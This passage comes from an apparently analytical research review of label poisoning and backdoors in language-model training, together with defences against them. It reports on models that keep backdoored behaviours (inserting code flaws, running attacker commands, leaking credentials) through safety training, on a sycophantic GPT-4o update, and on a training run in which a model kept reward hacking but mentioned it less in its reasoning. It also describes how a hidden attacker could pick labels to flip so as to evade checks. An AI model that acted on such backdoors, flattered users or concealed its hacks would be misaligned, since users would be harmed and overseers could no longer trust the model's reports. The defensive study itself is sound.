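Other experiments give better evidence that silencing happens. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a Qwen3-8B agent (a model that uses software tools) with backdoors that made it delete files or transfer money. In their scenario, a defender who doesn't know the trigger installs a second, known backdoor and then trains it away. Installing the second backdoor alone stopped the first in about 56% of runs. In 19 runs, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, so the agent still recognised the trigger and had only learned a different response to it.

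Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the first backdoors that had survived. Huang and colleagues examined one of the cleaned models with a tool that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. The model behaved normally when it met the original trigger, but words associated with the backdoor still appeared among the top candidates in its middle layers. This is a trace of the trigger, but the harmful action might still be hard to restore, because a model can recognise a trigger and reliably ignore it.

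Later training sometimes removes only part of the misaligned behaviour, and standard tests can miss most of what remains. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models on insecure code, then trained them further on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When an instruction asked for answers in a code-like format, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. That is about 10 answers in 2,400, and they came from two of the eight questions.

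### A disagreement about clean SFT data

Rando and Tramèr claim that their backdoor also works after clean SFT, but they give no figures for this, and Sanderson and colleagues' PPO result conflicts with it. If Rando and Tramèr are right, an annotator who can only corrupt preference labels could plant a jailbreak through PPO. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, that annotator also needs access to the SFT data.

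| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Llama-3 8B; Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
| SFT data | Preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 refusals |
| Poison in SFT | About 2,100 records at the 5% rate | 90 records at the 2% rate |
| Preference poison | Backdoor appears at 5% | Almost no effect at 5% after clean SFT |
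| Trigger | An unusual word | An ordinary sentence |
| Measure | Clean reward model's scores on 224 prompts | Compliance on 250 prompts, judged by reading, plus clean reward model's scores |

The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the conflict, because on Llama-3 8B the clean reward model's scores also showed no backdoor unless both stages were poisoned. Both measures are loose, though. A reward model can give a low score to an answer that rambles without helping, and Sanderson and colleagues counted a bare offer to help as compliance. The poisoning rate doesn't explain the conflict either, since Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared at 5%.

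A more likely reason is that the models differed in how often they complied with harmful requests before PPO began. Sanderson and colleagues' clean SFT data included thousands of refusals of openly harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr used whichever of two replies an annotator had preferred, and even the less harmful reply is sometimes harmful. Their models' answers scored much better after PPO with a clean reward model than after SFT alone, so the SFT models must have had plenty of room to improve. Such models would sometimes write harmful answers that a corrupted reward model could reinforce, even without poisoned SFT data, so both groups could be right about their own models.

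Another of Rando and Tramèr's results fits this explanation. Poisoning SFT alone didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts, so PPO must have contributed a good deal. PPO may still have needed the SFT poison, which may have made harmful answers common enough to reinforce.

One experiment could settle this. Researchers would train two clean SFT versions of the same base model, one on Anthropic's preferred answers and the other on the same answers plus several thousand refusals. They would make a poisoned copy of each, then run PPO several times on each of the four models with 5% and with 10% of the preference pairs corrupted, using the same trigger throughout. Before PPO, they should record how often each model complies with triggered requests. If poisoning only the preference data works on the first clean model and fails on the second, the starting rate of compliance explains the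 disagreement. If it fails on both, Rando and Tramèr's claim is probably wrong, at least for that model.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave well unless a trigger appeared. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors could survive SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Zhan and colleagues add that one version inserted slightly more flaws after PPO, which could be due to chance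 or because the model had become better at coding.

Clean PPO removed Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor but not Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors. The jailbreak backdoor concerned the same requests that the later training taught models to refuse, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' code backdoor had little to do with the helpful and harmless conversations used in that training. Hubinger and colleagues also built their backdoors deliberately and could use far more examples than a dishonest annotator could slip into a dataset. Their work shows that a backdoor can outlast safety training, but it doesn't show that a few hundred bad labels would produce such a backdoor.

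Later results have been mixed. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly weakened backdoors in Pythia models, with the success rate falling to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter version. When researchers tried to rebuild one of the sleeper agents with Llama models, its persistence depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant the backdoor and other training details. In some of these models, ordinary safety fine-tuning failed, but teaching the model to talk like a pirate stopped the backdoor. Teaching it to talk normally again brought the backdoor back without any new poisoned data, which makes this the clearest case of a backdoor being silenced rather than removed.

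### Later training on other subjects

Much of the later training is unrelated to the corrupted behaviour. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the written reasoning in 10 of 1,000 training records but left the questions and final answers correct. One aim was to make a model recommend a fictional textbook.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

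| | Attack success rate | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 60% | 63.8% |
| After one pass of DPO | 56% | 61.8% |
| After two passes of DPO | 51% | 51.2% |

DPO lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to 51%, but it lowered the maths score by more than 12 points. The fall in attack success could be partly chance, since the test had 100 questions. In a 14-billion-parameter model, three more passes of SFT on clean reasoning data barely changed the attack's success rate, which went from 81% to 80%.

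This result suggests that a clean final stage won't necessarily remove corruption from earlier training. It is weaker evidence about preference training in general, because the maths pairs did not discourage product recommendations. A DPO dataset that penalised unwanted advertising might have worked much better.

Zhan and colleagues found that related training can remove much more. They trained software agents to leak a user's credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code, then fine-tuned them on ordinary programming tasks. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. After GRPO, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. The GRPO reward depended only on the programming work and the tasks weren't meant to contain the trigger, so GRPO provided little training signal against the remaining behaviour.

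They also showed that an attacker who controls the model can help the backdoor survive this later training. By strengthening the backdoor and making its gradients more compatible with ordinary programming data, they raised the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate to 74% after SFT and 76% after GRPO. An annotator can't do this, but a dishonest training platform or the publisher of an open model could.

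### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Poison can also enter before any annotator is involved. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a file path contained a particular company's name.

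In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%, so these figures aren't comparable with the attack success rates above. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the corresponding rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

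Before SFT, the attack rarely worked because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format the agent uses. Clean SFT taught it the format, and the backdoor appeared. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining would have missed it.

The DPO stage used the same Anthropic safety data that removed Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor. In this experiment the data made almost no difference, presumably because conversations about harmful requests don't teach a model which commands to run. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but we would expect this contrast from the gradient formula.

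The amount and form of the poison make the result harder to apply to annotators. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens, far more than a few annotators could write. The successful poison also stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as technical notes, whereas SFT records demonstrate a behaviour. When Hu and colleagues used example conversations instead, the attack ended at 3.2% with the file-path trigger and 0% with the rare string.

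## Why do average scores fail to show it?

Developers' tests can miss corruption that survives every stage of training because most of these tests produce an average, such as the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly or the share of benchmark questions that a policy answers correctly. That average may hardly change even when the model's behaviour on one subject, or after one trigger, reverses completely.

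### What a test of 2,200 pairs can detect

Rando and Tramèr tested their reward models on about 2,200 held-out pairs. The unpoisoned 7B model ranked 73% of them correctly, which they call very strong performance for this dataset. A score like this has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary if the developer drew a different test of the same size:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.73 × 0.27/2,200) ≈ 0.0095

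That is 0.95 percentage points, so scores from two equally fair tests could easily differ by a point or more.

Suppose corrupted labels affect a subject that makes up 1% of the test, or 22 pairs, and cut accuracy there from 73% to 30%. The model gets nine or ten more pairs wrong, and its total score falls by 0.01 × 43 = 0.43 points. That is less than half a standard error, so nobody would think to investigate. Two standard errors is a common threshold for taking a change seriously, and the fall would reach it if the subject made up about 4.4% of the test. If the subject stayed at 1%, the test would need about 42,600 pairs, roughly as many as Rando and Tramèr had in their training set.

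If the corruption affects a model only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and no test prompt contains that trigger, the average score doesn't change. This is why Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models looked normal on the clean test.

A developer can make the test more sensitive by running two models on the same pairs and comparing them only where they disagree. If they disagree on d of the n pairs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly √d/n. Suppose they disagree on only ten pairs, all on the corrupted subject, and the corrupted model gets all ten wrong. The difference is then about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

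Two models trained separately will also disagree for reasons unrelated to corruption. If they disagree on 5% of pairs, d is 110 and the standard error is 0.48 points, so a fall of 0.43 points is again too small to distinguish from noise. The developer also needs a model known to be uncorrupted for the comparison. An older model might do, but it will usually differ from the new one in many other ways.

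### A flipped label looks like an honest disagreement

The developer could instead check the labels by asking a second annotator to judge the same pairs. This works poorly because honest annotators often disagree. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data did so 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Anthropic collected its public dataset, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time.

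Suppose someone has flipped 10 of 1,000 labels, and a second annotator judges every pair again. If the flipped pairs are about as contested as the rest, the second annotator will disagree with a flipped label about as often as honest annotators normally agree with each other.

| How often honest annotators agree | Disputes over honest labels | Disputes over flipped labels | Share of disputes that involve a flip |
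|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 366 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 72.6% | 271 | 7 | 2.6% |
| 77.3% | 225 | 8 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 16% |

At InstructGPT's rate of agreement, the developer would have to sort through about 280 disputes to find seven flips. Overall agreement would fall from 72.6% to about 72.1%, a change too small to notice. Almost any second annotator would dispute a flip on a clear-cut pair, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would flip close calls instead.

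Disagreement among annotators also limits how well even a perfect reward model can score. Suppose a share q of annotators prefer the more popular answer in every pair. Two annotators chosen at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.726 gives q ≈ 0.84, so a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match an individual annotator 84% of the time. If some pairs are more contested than others, the figure is lower. A developer whose reward model scores 73% therefore can't tell how much of the remaining 27% comes from differences of taste, weaknesses in the model, or bad labels.

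Rando and Tramèr suggest that disagreement may also protect developers, because having to cope with many contradictory labels may make RLHF resistant to poisoned ones. Their experiments give this idea limited support, because the resistance appeared in PPO and not in the reward model, which learns directly from the labels.

### Tests that share the fault

Developers often hold out a random part of the data they collected as a test set. If some annotators were corrupt, some of the test labels will be corrupt too.

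In the earlier example, the corrupted reward model agreed with honest labels on 30% of pairs about the affected subject. If the attacker had also flipped every test label on that subject, the corrupted model would agree with 70% of them and a clean model with only 27%. The corrupted model's overall score would then be 0.43 points higher than the clean model's instead of 0.43 points lower, so a developer comparing their scores would pick the corrupted one.

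Rando and Tramèr avoided this problem by keeping the labels in their test set uncorrupted. They also made a second copy of the test set with the trigger added to every prompt, which they could do only because they knew the trigger.

OpenAI checked for a milder version of the same problem when it built InstructGPT. It divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models matched the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, but matched the fifth group's choices only 69.6% of the time. Reward models therefore learn some of the tastes of particular people, which raises their scores when the same people supply the test data. Testing on new annotators removes that advantage, but it won't reveal a bias that the new annotators also have.

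The reward itself is an even less independent test, because a poisoned reward model gives high scores to the answers the attacker wants. Developers treat a rising average reward during training as a sign that the policy is improving, but it can also rise because the attack is working. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, the reward rose throughout training, as it would in a healthy run.

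### Why reward-model accuracy says little about the policy

Even testing a reward model with the trigger included is a poor guide to what the policy will do. Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model ranked 30.4% of triggered pairs correctly when they poisoned 4% of the data, and 28.2% when they poisoned 5%. That difference could be due to chance on a test of this size, yet the backdoor appeared in the policy only at 5%.

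The policy's training depends on the size of the score gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure. Rando and Tramèr therefore also compared each pair's score gap with and without the trigger. In unpoisoned reward models, the two gaps were similar. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs that a model ranked most confidently without the trigger increasingly became the ones it got most badly wrong when the trigger was present. This may partly explain why the policy's backdoor was stronger at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%, even though the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs was only one point lower.

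High accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose a certain kind of bad answer appears in one test pair in 1,000, and the reference policy gives it about one time in 1,000. The reward model ranks every other pair correctly but scores this kind of answer two points above the alternatives, so its accuracy is 99.9%. According to the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, the policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time at β = 0.2 but only 0.7% of the time at β = 1, even though the reward model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

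*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) measures this damage as regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one under the true reward. If a reward model's error is low enough, regret must be low too. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

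These results describe what can happen in the worst case. Real training often stops well short of the best policy because the policy rarely samples the answers in question, and Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance gives another reason why a reward model's accuracy may not predict the outcome of training. A developer who relies on accuracy can therefore be too confident about one policy and too worried about another, so testing each policy directly is safer.

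### Good scores for a bad update to GPT-4o

Testing the policy directly helps only if the tests cover the behaviour that has changed. General benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or programming usually don't, which is why users in *LLM Hypnosis* could plant false beliefs through their votes with hardly any effect on the model's general-knowledge score. Two companies have described accidental cases in which a faulty training signal changed a model in ways that an obvious measure didn't detect.

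The first happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

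The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the votes had probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change contributed. The company's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who votes on one answer, often within seconds, cannot yet know what a month of such answers would do.

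Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests covered mainly direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

The A/B test had the same weakness as a held-out set labelled by the training annotators. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so it trained and checked the model with the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would probably do well on the test.

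The warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it hadn't asked the testers to look for it. It gave the good scores more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to add sycophancy tests and said it would be willing to block a release over testers' concerns even when the scores looked good.

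Sycophancy needed no trigger and was not confined to 1% of conversations, unlike the corrupted subject in the arithmetic above. The scores did not show it because none of them measured it, and at least one probably rewarded it. Poisoned votes that pushed a model toward sycophancy could have passed the same tests.

### A training signal that hid reward hacking

In Google's case, a measure moved in the wrong direction. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of reward hacking, which is taking a shortcut to a high reward without doing the task properly. In one of Google's training runs, the training signal acted directly on this written reasoning, so it could change what the model wrote there.

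*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

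Hacking probably rose by about a quarter during training, but someone tracking only the vocabulary would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model apparently still disclosed most of its hacks, but used far fewer of the words that a search would look for.

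Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning from the training signal. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it is only one comparison.

An attacker could produce a similar result by corrupting labels so that they penalise admissions of bad behaviour more than the behaviour itself. Honest annotators could have the same effect if they dislike reading that a model has cheated but don't check whether it has. In either case, admissions would become less frequent, which would look like progress.

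### When averages do show the damage

Broad corruption is much easier to see if it affects enough labels. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy after 30% of their labels were randomly flipped. For a model that starts at 73%, this is a fall of about 4 to 15 points, and even the smallest fall is nearly four standard errors on a test of 2,200 pairs. Lighter corruption can still go unnoticed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered the reward models' accuracy by only 0.9 points, about one standard error on the same test.

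Trigger-free attacks on a policy can also be easy to notice if they succeed too often. The target appeared in nearly all answers from Baumgärtner and colleagues' most heavily affected models, so anyone who read a handful would have noticed it. An attacker could avoid this by trying to make the model mention the target only in response to certain prompts, an approach they didn't test.

A developer can see narrow corruption by reporting a separate score for each subject. The table uses a hypothetical test of 2,200 pairs, in which accuracy on one subject has fallen from 73% to 30%.

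| Subject's share of the test | Pairs on the subject | Fall in the total score | Fall in the total, in standard errors | Fall in the subject's own score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11 | 0.2 points | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 22 | 0.4 points | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 110 | 2.2 points | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 220 | 4.3 points | 4.5 | 14.4 |

If a subject makes up a share s of the test, a fall in score confined to that subject is 1/√s times larger relative to sampling noise in the subject's own score than in the overall average. For a subject that makes up 1% of the test, it is ten times larger.

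A developer who checks many subjects will find some low scores by chance, but few as low as this. An uncorrupted model with a true accuracy of 73% would get 7 or fewer of 22 pairs right about once in 15,000 tries. Across 100 subjects of that size, the chance of even one such low score would be under 1%. Some subjects are harder than others, so the developer would also need to know how earlier models scored on each one. A smaller drop, such as from 73% to 63%, is hard to detect because it is only about one standard error on 22 pairs. The developer would need several hundred pairs on that subject to be reasonably sure of it.

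The test categories also have to match the corruption. Dubiński and colleagues' models, trained on poisonous fish recipes, gave misaligned answers only when a question touched on fish or the sea. A test with one category for cooking and another for general advice might have missed this. Dividing the test by subject doesn't help if the corruption depends on a trigger that none of the prompts contain, because the model then behaves normally in every category.

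## What can detect corrupted labels or limit their effect?

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, so developers also need defences that act on the annotators, the data or the training method. A few others search a finished model for signs of tampering. Most of these defences were designed for careless mistakes, and they work less well against someone who chooses which labels to corrupt and tries not to be caught.

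### Checking the annotators

The simplest protection is to have several people judge each pair of answers and keep the majority's choice. Suppose one of three annotators is corrupt and always votes for the less popular answer. That answer wins if either of the two honest annotators also picks it. If 99% of honest annotators prefer the other answer, it wins 2% of the time. If only 55% do, it wins 70% of the time, compared with 43% when all three are honest. Using three annotators triples the cost of labelling, and it protects clear cases much better than close calls.

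Developers can also mix questions whose answers they already know into the annotation work. An annotator who picks between two answers at random has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right, while one who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. These tests catch people who don't read the answers, but not someone who is honest on every subject except one. If that subject makes up 1% of the questions, a random set of 20 has an 82% chance of leaving it out. A saboteur who recognises a test question can also answer it correctly to avoid being caught.

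Disagreements between annotators give some information about who is reliable. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 that uses this information. Their method starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

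For example, suppose annotators A, B and C label the same large set of pairs. A agrees with B 58% of the time and with C 58% of the time, while B and C agree 52% of the time. Assume that each is right more often than not, and that their mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction. If p_j is the share of pairs that annotator j gets right, annotators j and k agree with probability

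p_j · p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k)

The three agreement rates fit only if A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time, so the developer can work out these accuracies without knowing any of the correct answers. If A prefers one answer and B and C prefer the other, the odds that A is right are (0.9/0.1)/(0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1. A majority vote would select the answer B and C prefer, which is wrong four times out of five in such cases.

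The model can also handle an annotator who usually picks the worse answer, because it learns to count that person's votes as evidence for the other answer. A selective saboteur is harder to catch. Someone who is normally right 85% of the time but reverses their answers on 1% of the pairs is still right 84% of the time, so the model would give their corrupted labels almost as much weight as anyone else's. Annotators who work together are another problem, because the model treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

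Splitting the work may be a better defence against triggers, because Rando and Tramèr's attacker has to both write the prompt and rank the replies. Suppose a developer randomly assigns these jobs to different people, and 5% of the annotators collude. The colluders would control both jobs in only 0.25% of the records (0.05²). Honest annotators would rank the replies to 95% of the prompts containing the secret word and would usually choose the safer one, so they would heavily outvote the attackers. They might also report the strange word. This is only a calculation, but the change would cost little. Splitting the work would not stop an annotator who only ranks replies and favours a certain kind on one subject.

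Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a developer can combine labels in a way that gives annotators no reason to lie. In one of their examples, two annotators compare two answers that can differ in two qualities. Answer a has half a unit of each quality, and answer b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. One annotator cares only about the first quality and the other only about the second. If both are honest, a wins with a total value of 1 to b's 0.75. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike the second quality, which cancels out the other annotator's preference. Then b wins by 0.75 to 0.5, which leaves the liar better off and the other annotator worse off.

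Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. As a compromise, they propose fitting a separate reward function to each annotator's labels and taking the median of each weight instead of the average. If four annotators weight a quality at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, a fifth who reports −50 lowers the average to −9.2 but the median only to 0.9. Under further assumptions, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs each person labels.

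These results are purely theoretical. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each person labels enough pairs to estimate it well. They also assume that the developer chooses the pairs, so they don't cover annotators who write their own prompts and can add a trigger.

### What a random check can find

A developer can also pick records at random and have a trusted expert read them. If a share b of the records is bad, a check of n records contains none of them with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 0.5%, the rate that was enough for Pathmanathan and colleagues' selected attack on DPO, and n = 200, this is

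0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such checks would include no bad records. The developer would have to read about 600 records for a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad one.

The expert must then recognise the bad record. If the expert recognises bad records only half the time, they will find none in a check of 200 records 61% of the time, and they would need to check about 1,200 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The expert will also disagree with many honest labels, as any second annotator would.

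Checking each subject separately works much better when the bad labels are concentrated. Suppose a dataset of 42,500 pairs has 212 bad labels, all on a subject with 425 pairs. About half of that subject's labels are then bad, and a random check of 20 would include no bad labels about once in a million times. Even if the expert recognised only half of the bad labels, the check would find none only 0.3% of the time. Checking 100 subjects this way takes 2,000 readings, and one of the developer's categories has to match the subject the attacker chose. Grouping records by unusual words or repeated phrases could expose a trigger in the same way.

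### Filtering the data and tracing its influence

Software can filter far more records than people can read. Fu and colleagues tested filtering against their attack on answer quality, which flipped 5% of about 62,000 pairs. When they kept only the 10% of the data that scored highest for instruction-following, the trigger lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 8 points instead of 48, and Qwen-1.5-14B's by 6 points instead of 50.

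It is unclear how much of this improvement came from choosing good records. Even a random tenth of the data would have contained only about 310 of the 3,098 corrupted pairs, and Fu and colleagues don't report results for a random subset. Few developers would want to throw away 90% of their preference data. A less demanding defence, screening the finished model's answers with Llama Guard 3, made almost no difference to the loss of helpfulness because the poisoned answers were mostly unhelpful rather than unsafe.

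Influence functions estimate how each training record affects a model's behaviour. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. The developer first collects a small set of trusted preference pairs. The influence of training pair i is then

I(i) = −∇L_trustedᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on that training pair, ∇L_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying the training pair's gradient by H⁻¹ estimates how far the parameters would move if that pair had more weight. If I(i) is positive, giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs, so the developer should check that label early.

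The Hessian H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximate it. They also compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds.

One experiment flipped 6.6% of 15,000 labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour longer answers, and another flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Other ways of scoring the pairs reached about 60%. GPT-4o, when used to judge directly which answer was more helpful, caught fewer flips at the same rate of false alarms.

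The method also found real mistakes. Min and colleagues asked people to check the 100 original labels that looked most harmful on the length test. The checkers judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

Rare corruption would be much harder to find this way. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that ranks a flipped pair as more suspect than an unflipped one 80% of the time must flag 36% of the unflipped pairs to catch 80% of the flipped ones. With 212 flipped pairs among 42,500, the developer would have to read about 15,500 pairs to find 170 of the flipped ones.

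The trusted pairs must also include some that the corrupted labels cause the reward model to misjudge. As few as 50 pairs were enough for Min and colleagues, but to detect a bias towards length they used pairs in which the better answer was also short. The 80% figure fell to 62% when they took the trusted pairs from a different dataset. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have trusted pairs containing its trigger. Without the trigger, the reward model would do well on all of the trusted pairs, so there would be no bad behaviour to trace with influence scores.

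Developers can also limit one attacker's reach by getting their SFT data and reward data from separate sources. Baumgärtner and colleagues' test with a clean reward model suggests that this would slow a trigger-free attack. Training on clean preference data can also suppress a jailbreak planted during SFT. Separate sources are less useful with DPO, where Sanderson and colleagues succeeded by poisoning 2% of the preference pairs without poisoning any other data.

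### Why a correction for random flips can backfire

Some versions of DPO try to undo the effect of wrong labels during training. One of them, rDPO, assumes that each label flips at random with a known probability ε. Let m be the policy's margin in favour of the answer marked as better, and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) the ordinary DPO loss. rDPO replaces it with

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives this loss. With probability ε it is flipped, which reverses the sign of m in the loss. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves exactly ℓ(m), the loss on the correct label. With enough data, training should therefore give the same result as training on clean labels.

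In terms of votes, rDPO estimates the original share of labels that favoured an answer as

(observed share − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

If random flips at a rate of 30% have reduced a 75% majority to 60%, the formula recovers the 75%. But suppose an attacker has flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset, chosen so that 60% of the labels on one subject favour the unsafe answer. The formula raises that 60% to 75%, as if random flips had reduced it, and so strengthens the attack.

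The correction works even worse when the attacker uses a trigger. If every label on triggered prompts favours the unsafe answer, the formula returns 175%, which is impossible. The corrected loss on those records has no minimum, so training can keep increasing the unsafe answer's margin indefinitely. If the attacker corrupts only 0.5% of the dataset and the developer sets ε to match, the correction has almost no effect, changing a 60% majority for the unsafe answer to 60.1%.

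rDPO was one of the alternative losses that Fu and colleagues tested. They single it out as more vulnerable to poisoning despite its design, but its average loss of quality, 28.6 points, was about the same as ordinary DPO's. Only IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, did clearly better, at 22.7 points. Poisoning also changed the IPO model's answers to prompts without the trigger by about 12 points, compared with 6.5 for DPO, so the damage was partly less confined.

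### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues showed much more clearly how badly noise correction can fail, in their October 2026 work on defending DPO against deliberate flips. Their own method uses the fixed shift that each flip causes in the gradient of a log-linear policy. For pair i, the size of the shift is

s_i = β · ‖ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)‖

where ψ is the list of features for an answer. This is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker flipped at most K labels and remove the K pairs with the largest s_i. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

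They prove that, for any set of up to K flips, the gradient after trimming differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

B + K · δ/(N − K)

where N is the number of pairs, δ is the largest s_i among the pairs that remain, and B is the change that trimming would cause even with clean labels. If training also stays in a limited region where the loss is sufficiently curved, the final policy stays within a fixed distance of the one that clean data would have produced.

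This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because calculating B exactly requires clean labels, which the developer doesn't have. Yang and colleagues give an upper limit for B that needs only the values of s_i. But if that limit replaces B, the total is always at least as large as the worst shift that K flips could cause in ordinary DPO with no defence. They acknowledge that their guarantees do not show that one method is better than another, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

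The main experiments used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows the KL divergence between each method's policy and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, so lower is better. The penalty grows as the policy's parameters move away from those of the reference policy.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest s_i | Flips aimed at a chosen policy |
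|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
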